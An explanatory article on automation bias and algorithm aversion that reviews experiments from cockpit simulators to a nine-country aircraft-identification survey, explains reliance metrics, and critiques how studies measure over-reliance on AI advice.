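# Automation bias: how people rely on AI recommendations across countries and framings

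## What is automation bias, and how does it differ from algorithm aversion?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits. Researchers now look for it wherever software advises a person who makes the final decision, in hospitals, police forces, welfare offices and armies. They call the source of the recommendation the decision aid. It is usually a computer system, but in many experiments a human analyst fills the role for comparison.

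Automation bias matters because many safety arrangements rely on a person who can overrule the machine. If that person mostly agrees with the machine, right or wrong, the arrangement protects less than it seems to. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude from cases in cars, airliners and missile defence that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent every accident.

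The bias leads to two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, Skitka asked students to imagine a new car that has the usual gauges and an on-board computer that monitors the engine. Suppose the computer warns that the engine has lost oil pressure, but the gauges correctly read normal. A driver who switches off the engine and calls a tow truck has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. Now suppose the temperature needle climbs into the red and the computer gives no warning. A driver who carries on for that reason has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

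### From the cockpit to AI advice

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, traced both errors to a heuristic, or mental shortcut, in which pilots rely on the computer's message instead of checking their other instruments. They tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most dials, on simulated flights that gave them chances to make each kind of error.

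Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a well-known simulation from this period, in which an alerting display falsely showed an engine fire to pilots on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway.

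That result doesn't show whether the pilots would have done better without the display. Skitka, Mosier and a NASA colleague, Mark Burdick, tested this for omission errors with 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Half the students had an automated monitor that prompted them when something needed a response, and half had only the gauges and a map. The experimenters told the first group that the monitor could fail and that the gauges never did. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to prompt students six times when a response was needed and gave a wrong instruction six times.

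Skitka reports that students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the monitor also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted them. Only one student obeyed none.

These figures became the standard evidence for automation bias, and Aviation Today led with them as percentages. Its article left out that, across all 100 events, students with the monitor gave more correct responses than students without it (88.67 against 83.68). Automation bias led students with the monitor to make errors they would rarely have made without it, but the monitor prevented more errors than it caused.

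People who use AI recommendations are in much the same position as people who monitor cockpit automation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools. It cites evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and finds that evidence on generative AI has accumulated since the January 2025 edition. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, and the report gives no general rate. It treats the bias as one of several risks to human autonomy and finds major gaps in research on those risks, because researchers have little access to records of real use and few studies follow people over time. The report therefore supports the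 claim that people over-rely on AI in some settings, but it gives no basis for estimating how often a particular doctor or analyst will do so.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on algorithm aversion seems to point the opposite way. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's recommendation although the evidence favours following it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave participants the application data of real business-school students and asked them to forecast how well each student had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. In a practice stage, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, some saw how their own did, some saw both and some saw neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

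The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error in the business-school task and 90 to 97 per cent more in a task about airline passenger numbers. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, this held clearly even for participants who had seen the model beat the human. Seeing a human's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human.

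Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives late. The driver would dismiss that mistake, but would hesitate to use a GPS again if it made the same one.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the reverse in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average. The researchers measured how far the second guess moved towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. People moved 0.45 of the way when the advice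 was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person.

Differences in what each team compared explain most of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after watching it err, whereas the people guessing weights had seen no record of the algorithm's errors. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, where nobody had seen any forecasts, participants chose the model more often than the human. They also complain, with some justice, that later writers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, a claim Dietvorst's team never made. Overconfidence also affects the choice when people weigh an algorithm against their own judgement. In a later experiment by Logg's team, the preference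 for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate.

People here showed algorithm appreciation without automation bias, because they preferred the algorithm to the crowd but still gave its advice too little weight. They moved 0.45 of the way from their first guess toward the advice. Logg and colleagues give 0.5 as the sensible rule for a single adviser, which is the same as averaging your own guess with one random stranger's. This advice pooled 415 guesses, so it deserved more weight than that.

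### Both errors in the same person

In experiments on visual classification, automation bias and algorithm aversion do not fit well on a single scale running from trusting people to suspicious ones. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had cadets at the US Military Academy decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, see a recommendation, and then confirm or change their answer. They compared the cadets with young members of the public from an earlier nine-country study. Switching to wrong AI advice counted as automation bias, and refusing correct AI advice counted as algorithm aversion. Both errors appeared in both groups within a single task of ten rounds.

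Those totals pool many people, so they cannot show that the same individuals made both errors. But one person can make both. Someone who has no idea when the aid is right, and tosses a coin whenever it disagrees with them, will over many rounds accept about half of the wrong advice and refuse about half of the right advice. According to the cadet study, high automation bias necessarily brings low algorithm aversion. That is true of a person who defers every time, but not of one who decides by coin toss.

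The labels also imply more than the behaviour shows. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a cadet who keeps a wrong answer may be sure of it without distrusting the algorithm. Their task can measure only commission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after a recommendation had appeared.

### Two shootdowns

Military writers often illustrate the two failures with a pair of accidents involving American air defence systems. Both systems can track and identify aircraft and, in some modes, fire without a human command. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the accidents because the Army and the Navy had taught their crews opposite habits.

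During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army's Patriot missile system twice misclassified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves only moments to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and the system had earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, however, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, a commission error. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures, with faults in the displays, the software and the operating rules.

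In the other, older case, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. In training, the Navy had made the sailors responsible for judgements and told them that parts of the system were prone to fail.

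The Vincennes is a weaker example than the Patriot because the two accounts of it leave unclear whether the crew showed algorithm aversion. The 2026 cadet study says the crew rejected the system's output, but the 2024 brief it cites as its source says only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". The crew could not have rejected information they had not taken in. If they misread their screens under stress, the incident shows that a correct machine does not guarantee a correct decision, but it shows little about distrust of machines.

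### Trust, reliance and what counts as bias

Trust is what a person says or feels about the source of advice, while reliance is what the person does with the advice. The two repeatedly diverged in the experiments above, although everyday speech and some questionnaires don't distinguish between them.

Surveys of how far people trust AI are a poor guide to how they will use it. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine said on a questionnaire after the flight that an alert on the display was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. The students in the simulator experiment believed the monitor's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94, yet they still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. People can also rely on a system less than their stated confidence suggests. In the studies by Dietvorst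 and colleagues, participants who had seen the statistical model perform rated their confidence in the model and in the human about equally, but most then bet on the human.

Judging reliance from a single decision can be misleading. A person who follows wrong advice has made a mistake, but following it may have been the best choice available. Suppose an aid is right nine times in ten, while a person working alone is right six times in ten and can't tell which cases the aid gets wrong. The person's best policy is to follow the aid every time. They will then accept wrong advice in one case in ten, but these errors aren't a sign of bias, because overruling the aid on a hunch would lead to more errors.

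Skitka found that people behave much like this when they know how reliable each source is. Seventy students imagined a damaged aircraft in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Before each of 18 choices, the experimenters told them how often each source was right. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Following a computer that is right 80 per cent of the time over gauges that are right half the time is not bias, even though it would sometimes mean shutting down the wrong engine.

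The simulator experiment was different because the students had better information on the same screen. They knew the gauges were always right, and a glance at them would have exposed the wrong instruction. Even so, whether the students relied too much on the prompts depends on how much attention checking each one took from their other tasks, such as steering with a joystick. A Patriot operator with seconds to decide had even less time to check. To show that someone follows advice more than its accuracy warrants, an experimenter needs many decisions by that person, the aid's error rate, and some measure of how well the person does alone.

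## How does an experiment measure automation bias?

Most experimenters who study automation bias ask people a question, show them a recommendation and let them answer again. Psychologists call this setup a judge-advisor system, in which the participant is the judge and the decision aid is the advisor. The first answer records what the person decided alone, so a change after the advice is a sign that the advice had some influence.

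Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Participants answered before seeing the AI's advice in 20 of the papers and saw the advice from the start in four. Some papers used both orders.

### One round, step by step

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a typical version online. In one of their three tasks, participants read seven facts about an American, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, then predicted whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and rated their confidence. Next they saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation. To show they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the facts it relied on. They then predicted again and rated their confidence again. Each participant did this for 50 cases. Some were advised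 by three or five AIs, but the figures below come from those advised by a single AI.

The aircraft task that the West Point cadets did works in the same way. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) designed it for their nine-country study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The study is a survey experiment, a questionnaire that randomly assigns each respondent a version of a task or description. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five clear images with no time limit and found out how they had done. They then did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only ten or seven seconds to look. After the participant's first answer, a "team member" recommended an identification, and the participant confirmed or changed the answer.

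The practice rounds give a rough measure of how well people do alone. The average score was 2.65 out of five, or 53 per cent, which is little better than guessing. Accuracy in the timed rounds was probably no higher, since the images were harder to read.

### What the experimenters leave to chance

The experiment randomized three things in each aircraft round with advice: whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was "still undergoing testing", and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. This made eight combinations, and a round without advice was the ninth condition.

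To study framing, researchers vary how they describe the advice or its source while keeping the recommendation the same. Apart from the label, the wording for the analyst and the algorithm was identical. If people switch more often when the advice is attributed to the algorithm, and the gap is too large to be chance, the label must be the reason.

Another reason the experiment has to randomize which advice is wrong is that a real classifier tends to fail on blurred or unusual images, which people also find hard. If people followed its wrong advice on those images, researchers couldn't tell whether they trusted the classifier or couldn't make out the aircraft themselves. Randomizing makes wrong advice equally likely on easy and hard images.

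In the rounds without advice, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. These rounds measure how well people do unaided, which the first answers in all the other rounds already measure. A more useful control would offer a second look without any advice. People who have had seven seconds to judge an aircraft will sometimes change their minds anyway, and researchers could subtract those changes from the switching they see after advice. A separate group that never expects advice would also help, by showing whether people take less care over a first answer when they know help is coming.

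Ten rounds are enough to compare large groups but too few to measure one person's automation bias. Each participant in the aircraft study received AI advice in four or five rounds, and the advice was wrong in about two of them. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, which leaves about one usable round per person. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the AI was wrong in 15 of the 50 cases and first answers were right 64 per cent of the time, so each participant had roughly ten usable cases.

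### Advice at once, imagined decisions and attitude questions

In many workplaces, people see the recommendation together with the case, and some experimenters copy that. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs and specifications from the start, and it was right for 75 per cent of the cars. With the plainest of four displays, they followed about 56 per cent of its wrong verdicts.

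The 56 per cent includes cases in which people would have misjudged the car without any advice, so the AI misled them less often than that. If people alone got 40 per cent of those cars wrong, for example, the AI would account for a net 16 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues didn't collect answers before showing the advice or include a group without advice, so their data can't establish how large the AI's share was. The design is adequate for their own question, which was whether one display produces better decisions than another.

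Asking people for a first answer makes them study the case before they see the advice, which a busy radiologist may not do. People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to drop it. Experiments that do this could therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice that is on the screen from the start.

Vignettes are further from behaviour, because respondents read about a situation and state what they would do in it, as Skitka's students did when they chose between the computer and the gauges of an imagined damaged aircraft. Vignettes are cheap and let researchers fix every fact, including the reliability of each instrument. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, discuss job tests built on the same idea. Such tests predict job performance, but they test judgement "at one remove", because candidates choose a described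 action instead of doing the work. This gap is serious for automation bias, because someone who reads in a vignette that the gauges are normal cannot make the pilot's mistake of not looking at them.

Attitude questions measure trust, not reliance. Horowitz and Kahn asked respondents how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister." Such answers predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, and so accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people whether they had felt pressure from the AI. The answers correlated significantly with switching in only one of nine groups, though each group had only about 30 people, too few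 to detect a weak link.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

When advice contradicts a person's first answer in a task with two options, either the advice or the first answer is right. The person then switches or keeps the first answer, so a contradicted trial has four possible outcomes. The names below follow *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). The numbers are invented and describe 100 contradicted trials.

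| | Person switches | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong, first answer right (30 trials) | Over-reliance, a commission error: 12 | Correct self-reliance: 18 |
| Advice right, first answer wrong (70 trials) | Correct AI reliance: 42 | Under-reliance: 28 |

Researchers calculate five rates from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Switches as a share of contradicted trials | 54/100 = 54% |
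| Over-reliance rate | Switches to wrong advice as a share of contradicted trials with wrong advice | 12/30 = 40% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept as a share of the same trials | 18/30 = 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | Wrong first answers kept as a share of contradicted trials with correct advice | 28/70 = 40% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to correct advice as a share of the same trials | 42/70 = 60% |

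RSR is therefore 100 per cent minus the over-reliance rate, and RAIR is 100 per cent minus the under-reliance rate.

All five leave out the rounds in which the aid agrees with the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because, when a person gives the same answer throughout, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement. But under the older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 papers, a person who ends up wrong after wrong advice has over-relied, even if they made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

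Researchers also calculate the switching rate in more than one way. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, divide the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements, as in the table. Horowitz and Kahn average over every round with advice, including those in which the aid agreed with the participant's first answer. If the aid agrees in half the rounds and nobody switches in them, a rate of 40 per cent by the first method becomes 20 per cent by the second.

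RAIR and RSR are informative only as a pair, because a person who never switches scores a perfect RSR and a RAIR of zero, and a person who always switches scores the reverse. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who got advice without explanations had an RSR of 72 per cent and a RAIR of only 30 per cent. This means they switched in 28 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong and in 30 per cent of those where it was right, a difference well within the margin of error. The team took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly stuck to their first answers, whatever the AI advised. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI's advice switched in 31 per cent of the cases where it was wrong and 39 per cent of those where it was right, which suggests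 some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Numerical answers need a different measure, because people can move part of the way. The weight of advice is the distance a person moved divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice, greater than 1 if they overshoot it, and undefined if their first guess equals the advice. Logg and colleagues' figures of 0.45 and 0.30 were averages of this measure. Unlike the over-reliance rate, it doesn't account for whether the advice was good, so a high weight alone is evidence of influence but not of bias.

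### The same errors over different denominators

In the invented set, people switched to wrong advice 12 times, which is 40 per cent of the 30 trials in which the advice was wrong, 12 per cent of the 100 contradicted trials and 22 per cent of the 54 switches. If the contradicted trials came from 250 rounds with advice, the 12 switches are also 4.8 per cent of those rounds. A researcher could call any of these percentages the automation bias rate.

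The 40 per cent figure describes how people respond when they are right and the aid is wrong. The 12 per cent figure also depends on how often the aid is wrong. If the same people received wrong advice in 60 of 100 trials instead of 30, they would follow it in 24 trials instead of 12, even though their behaviour hadn't changed.

Counts can also make one error look more common than the other. Under-reliance occurs 28 times in the invented set and over-reliance only 12 times, yet people made each error in 40 per cent of the cases where it was possible. Mishra and colleagues' results on used cars show the same effect in real data. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. But correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Participants overrode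 about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, so they had some sense of when the AI had erred.

In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues give two figures for automation bias in a comparison group of 702 young members of the public. It occurred in 9.0 per cent of 1,592 trials from the easier rounds, but its probability was 18.2 per cent in a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice. The first figure is lower mostly because it also counts trials with correct advice, which made up about half of the total.

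The 1,592 trials almost certainly include some in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, although the text describes them as trials in which the AI contradicted it. Each participant had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which makes about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. Advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict people in only about half of those. If the total includes rounds in which the AI agreed, the over-reliance rate as defined here would be higher than 18 per cent, because wrong advice that matches a wrong first answer gives nobody a reason to switch. The study's count of algorithm aversion may also include people who were right from the start and kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

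### When is switching the right choice?

Even a properly calculated over-reliance rate can include mistakes that come from a sensible policy of switching to the aid's answer. Whether switching is sensible depends on how accurate the person and the aid are.

Suppose that in a task with two options the person alone is right with probability p and the aid with probability q, and that their errors are independent, so that one being wrong makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong. They can disagree in two ways:

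- The aid is right and the person wrong, with probability q(1 − p).
- The person is right and the aid wrong, with probability p(1 − q).

Once they have disagreed, the probability that the aid is right is the first of these divided by their sum:

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

Switching makes a person more likely to be right when this is more than one half, which happens when q(1 − p) is larger than p(1 − q). Multiplying out gives q − pq > p − pq, which reduces to q > p. So a person who can't tell good advice from bad should switch whenever the aid is more accurate than they are.

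The values of p below are the average practice scores of the nine-country sample (0.53) and of the cadets (0.77). Participants never learned a figure for q, so 0.8 is an assumption about what a well-tested aid might achieve.

| Person alone (p) | Aid (q) | Chance that the aid is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

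If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, the average member of the public should switch to its answer whenever the two disagree, which would raise their accuracy from 53 to 80 per cent. The average cadet would gain only three percentage points by doing the same, so refusing to switch would be a much smaller error for a cadet.

The rule q > p holds even if the errors are not independent. Let b be the probability that both are right. Then the probability that only the aid is right is q − b, and the probability that only the person is right is p − b. The aid's probability is larger exactly when q > p. Shared errors change how often the two disagree and the average gain from each switch, but not which policy is better.

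Two other assumptions matter more. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but few commanders would see firing on a friendly aircraft and letting a hostile one pass that way. It also uses a single p for every case, although people are surer of some answers than of others. A participant who has clearly seen the tail and is 95 per cent sure should overrule an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, even if their average is far below 80 per cent. Researchers could allow for this by asking participants how confident they are in each first answer. Tsuchiya and Baba collected such ratings, as did Schemmer and colleagues, but both teams used them to measure how advice changes confidence.

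Schemmer and colleagues make the same distinction between errors that look random to the user and errors with a pattern. If the aid's errors look random, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. If the errors have a pattern that people can learn, they can judge case by case and may do better than either the person or the aid alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build a measure on this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare participants with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and they measure two kinds of loss separately. One comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to distinguish the cases where people should follow it from those where they should not.

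The invented set shows why the distinction is useful. People there ended up right in 60 of the 100 contradicted trials (they kept their answer in 18 of these and switched in 42). Had they switched every time, they would have been right in 70, though their over-reliance rate would have been 100 per cent. An experimenter who looked only at over-reliance would have advised them to switch less, which could have made them less accurate.

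Something similar may have happened in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, where the AI was right in 70 per cent of cases and participants' first answers were right in 64 per cent. In the income task, participants with one AI switched in 54 per cent of disagreements and finished with about 71 per cent of their answers right, roughly what they would have scored by always following the AI. In a task about predicting whether speed-daters wanted to meet again, participants switched in 43 per cent of disagreements, and the typical participant finished with 64 per cent right. Over-reliance was also higher in the income task, at 51 per cent against 44. The tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that switching raised accuracy, but it shows that a higher over-reliance rate can go with better decisions.

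### Wrong advice from a well-tested aid

In the aircraft study, half of the recommendations were wrong, so q was 0.5. The formula then reduces to 1 − p, and anyone who is right more than half the time should keep their first answer. Yet in half of the rounds with advice, participants read that the aid had been through extensive testing and training "to identify airplanes under these conditions". A participant with a p of 0.53 who took this to mean 80 per cent accuracy would expect the aid to be right in 78 per cent of disagreements and would switch every time. The researchers would then record an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent, even though the participant had reasoned correctly from the information provided.

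Participants had few ways of finding out how often the advice was wrong. They received feedback on their accuracy only in the practice rounds, before any advice appeared. In the easier rounds they could in principle check the aircraft against the guide, so switching against visible evidence is still a fair sign of bias. In the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so checking was often impossible.

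Schemmer and colleagues did much the same with hotel reviews. Their AI was 86 per cent accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of the ones participants saw. They told participants in general terms how the AI worked, but not how accurate it was. Participants could reasonably assume that a working AI would be right most of the time, but this wasn't true for the reviews they were shown.

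Experimenters make the aid err more often because useful trials, in which wrong advice contradicts a right first answer, are otherwise scarce. If people's first answers are right 53 per cent of the time (p = 0.53), an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time produces such a trial in about one round in ten. An aid that is right half the time does so in more than one round in four. Without the extra errors, a study with ten rounds per person would get only about one useful trial from each.

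The extra errors don't undermine a comparison between two descriptions, because chance gave both groups equally bad advice. But the frequency of commission errors doesn't carry over to a better aid. If people switch to wrong advice at 40 per cent of opportunities, they will do so in about 11 per cent of rounds when half the advice is wrong, but in only 4 per cent when a fifth of it is wrong. This assumes they behave the same way with both aids, and people who have learned to expect good advice might well check it less.

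To find out whether people rely on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, experimenters need to know how accurate participants think it is. They can state the figure, as Skitka did with the imagined engines, or give feedback for long enough that people learn it. They can also ask participants how often they think the aid is right and compare that with how often they switch to its answer. Participants who think the aid is right 80 per cent of the time when it is right only half the time have a false belief about the aid. They show automation bias in the strict sense if they know it is right half the time and do better alone, but still switch whenever it disagrees.

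### Why omission errors go unmeasured

All the rates above measure commission errors. In the aircraft task, there is always an aircraft on the screen and a question to answer, so participants can't overlook something because the aid failed to flag it. The rounds without advice don't measure such omissions either, because participants read that their team was out of reach and had no reason to take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

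Measuring omissions requires a task in which people can miss events. Skitka's flight simulator was such a task, and the group without a monitor showed how many events people would have missed anyway. An aircraft version might show a long stream of images in which most aircraft are friendly and the aid marks the suspicious ones. The measure would be the share of unmarked hostile aircraft that people with the aid miss, minus the share of the same aircraft that people without it miss. The sessions would have to be long, because a good aid rarely fails to mark a hostile aircraft. The test also couldn't ask for a first answer on each image, because that would make people look at unmarked images they might otherwise skip.

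## What did the nine-country aircraft experiment find?

Horowitz and Kahn designed the aircraft task because most earlier experiments on automation bias had used small samples from the United States, and few had dealt with military decisions. They surveyed 9,016 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represent all adults except in Russia and China, where they represent only urban adults. The polling companies YouGov and Deltapoll ran the surveys in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The detailed figures come from a June 2023 preprint. The abstract of Horowitz and Kahn's March 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly* gives the same conclusions.

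All nine governments had published an AI strategy, and eight of the countries ranked in the top 20 of a Stanford University index of national AI activity. Russia ranked lower, but its government had said it wanted to lead the field. The study therefore covers mostly countries that invest heavily in AI. It includes no countries in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

The two researchers preregistered the study, which means that they recorded their plan before they had the data. They tested four predictions:

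- People with the least background in AI will be averse to its advice, people with a middling amount will over-rely on it, and people with the most will rely on it about as much as they should.
- People who trust AI more will follow its advice more.
- People will follow an aid more if they read that it has had more testing and training.
- People who are more confident in their own ability will follow any aid less.

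### What respondents read about the aid

Kahn and colleagues print an example screen in which the advice comes from a human analyst, who has identified the aircraft as friendly. Below the advice and a sentence about the analyst's training, respondents see a reminder of their own first answer and a prompt to give a final one.

A "high-confidence" analyst or algorithm is one that "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", while a "low-confidence" one is "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so.

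Horowitz and Kahn use "confidence" for the assurance people draw from tests and standards, and "trust" for belief in a particular actor. They think trust grows out of familiarity. Respondents never learned how sure the aid was about a particular aircraft or how often it was right, though the labels are easy to misread as giving this information. The two kinds of aid are called "tested" and "unfinished" below to avoid confusion with a person's own confidence.

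### How often people switched

Respondents changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the 80,158 rounds in which they received advice. That figure includes rounds in which the aid agreed with them. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it contradicted the first answer about half the time, regardless of the respondent's skill. People therefore accepted about 46 per cent of the advice that contradicted them, or less if some switched after the aid had agreed.

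Horowitz and Kahn used regressions to estimate how each factor affected the rate, holding the other factors constant. They adjusted for country but did not set out to compare countries. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Change in switching | AI advice | Analyst's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harder rounds instead of easier ones | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Tested aid instead of an unfinished one | +1.7 | +1.6 |
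| Each extra practice image identified correctly | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Women compared with men | +3.5 | +3.4 |
| Each extra level of education | +0.7 | +0.5 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, but they are small, and even small effects can be significant with 40,000 rounds in each column. With AI advice, all the variables in the model, including country, together account for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in switching.

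The five harder rounds always came after the five easier ones, so the effect of difficulty is mixed up with the effect of time. It makes sense for people to rely on advice more when they can see less of the aircraft, but by the sixth round they may also have been tired or used to getting a colleague's advice. Shuffling the easy and hard rounds would have separated the two effects.

The testing description doesn't have that problem, because the experiment randomized it in every round. It had a real but small effect, raising switching from roughly 22 to 24 per cent, which is half the size of the gap between women and men. People who took "extensive testing" to mean that the aid was far more accurate than they were should have reacted much more strongly. Perhaps respondents didn't take it that way, or perhaps by the seventh or eighth round many were no longer reading the sentence. The experiment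 can't distinguish between these explanations, because it didn't measure how accurate respondents thought each aid was.

### Algorithm or analyst?

Horowitz and Kahn found that, on average, people switched more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm when the aid had been tested, but more often for the algorithm when the aid was unfinished. They suggest that people hold the two to different standards, placing the most confidence in a fully trained human but seeing a half-trained human as more error-prone than a half-trained machine.

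This explanation fits poorly with the regressions, which indicate that any crossover is very small. For the lines to cross, the testing description must have a larger effect for the analyst than for the algorithm, but in the regressions the effect is 1.6 points for the analyst and 1.7 for the algorithm. The regressions adjust for age, education and other characteristics, but this should change the estimates little because people were randomly assigned a description.

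In a separate model that pools all the rounds, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to switch when the advice came from an algorithm, but the comparison apparently includes rounds in which they got no advice. The model covers all 90,160 timed rounds in the study, although respondents got advice in only 80,158. In the other 10,002, the control rounds, their first answer stood, and the model apparently counts these rounds as decisions to stick with it.

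That alone is enough to create a lead for AI. Suppose that people switched in exactly 23 per cent of rounds with either source. The rounds without AI advice consist of 40,255 with an analyst and 10,002 with nobody. The switching rate across them would be

0.23 × 40,255 / 50,257 = 18.4 per cent.

The algorithm would then appear to lead by 4.6 points, even though the label made no difference at all.

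The model's fit statistics support this. If a yes-or-no outcome has a share p of yeses, its variance is p(1 − p), so p can be calculated from the variance. The pooled model's log-likelihood and R-squared imply a variance of about 0.160, and therefore a switching rate of 20.1 per cent. That is about the rate obtained by dividing the number of switches in 80,158 rounds by 90,160. The same calculation for the two separate models gives a switching rate of 22.8 per cent with AI advice and 22.3 per cent with an analyst's.

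In the aircraft task, people on average treated a recommendation much the same whether it was labeled as coming from a machine or a person. The actual gap was about half a percentage point, close to what chance alone could produce. Logg and colleagues found a much larger effect of the label when people guessed weights from photographs.

### Self-confidence, skill and luck

People who did better in practice switched less. With AI advice, respondents who had got all five practice images wrong switched in just over 25 per cent of rounds, and those who had got all five right switched in 18 per cent. High scorers also paid more attention to the aid's training. They switched in about 20 per cent of rounds with a tested algorithm and 16 per cent with an unfinished one, while low scorers switched at about the same rate with either. With a tested human analyst, though, respondents switched in around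 24 per cent of rounds whatever their practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn measure self-confidence by respondents' practice scores. They didn't ask people how confident they felt, but respondents had just seen which of their answers were right, so their scores must have affected their confidence.

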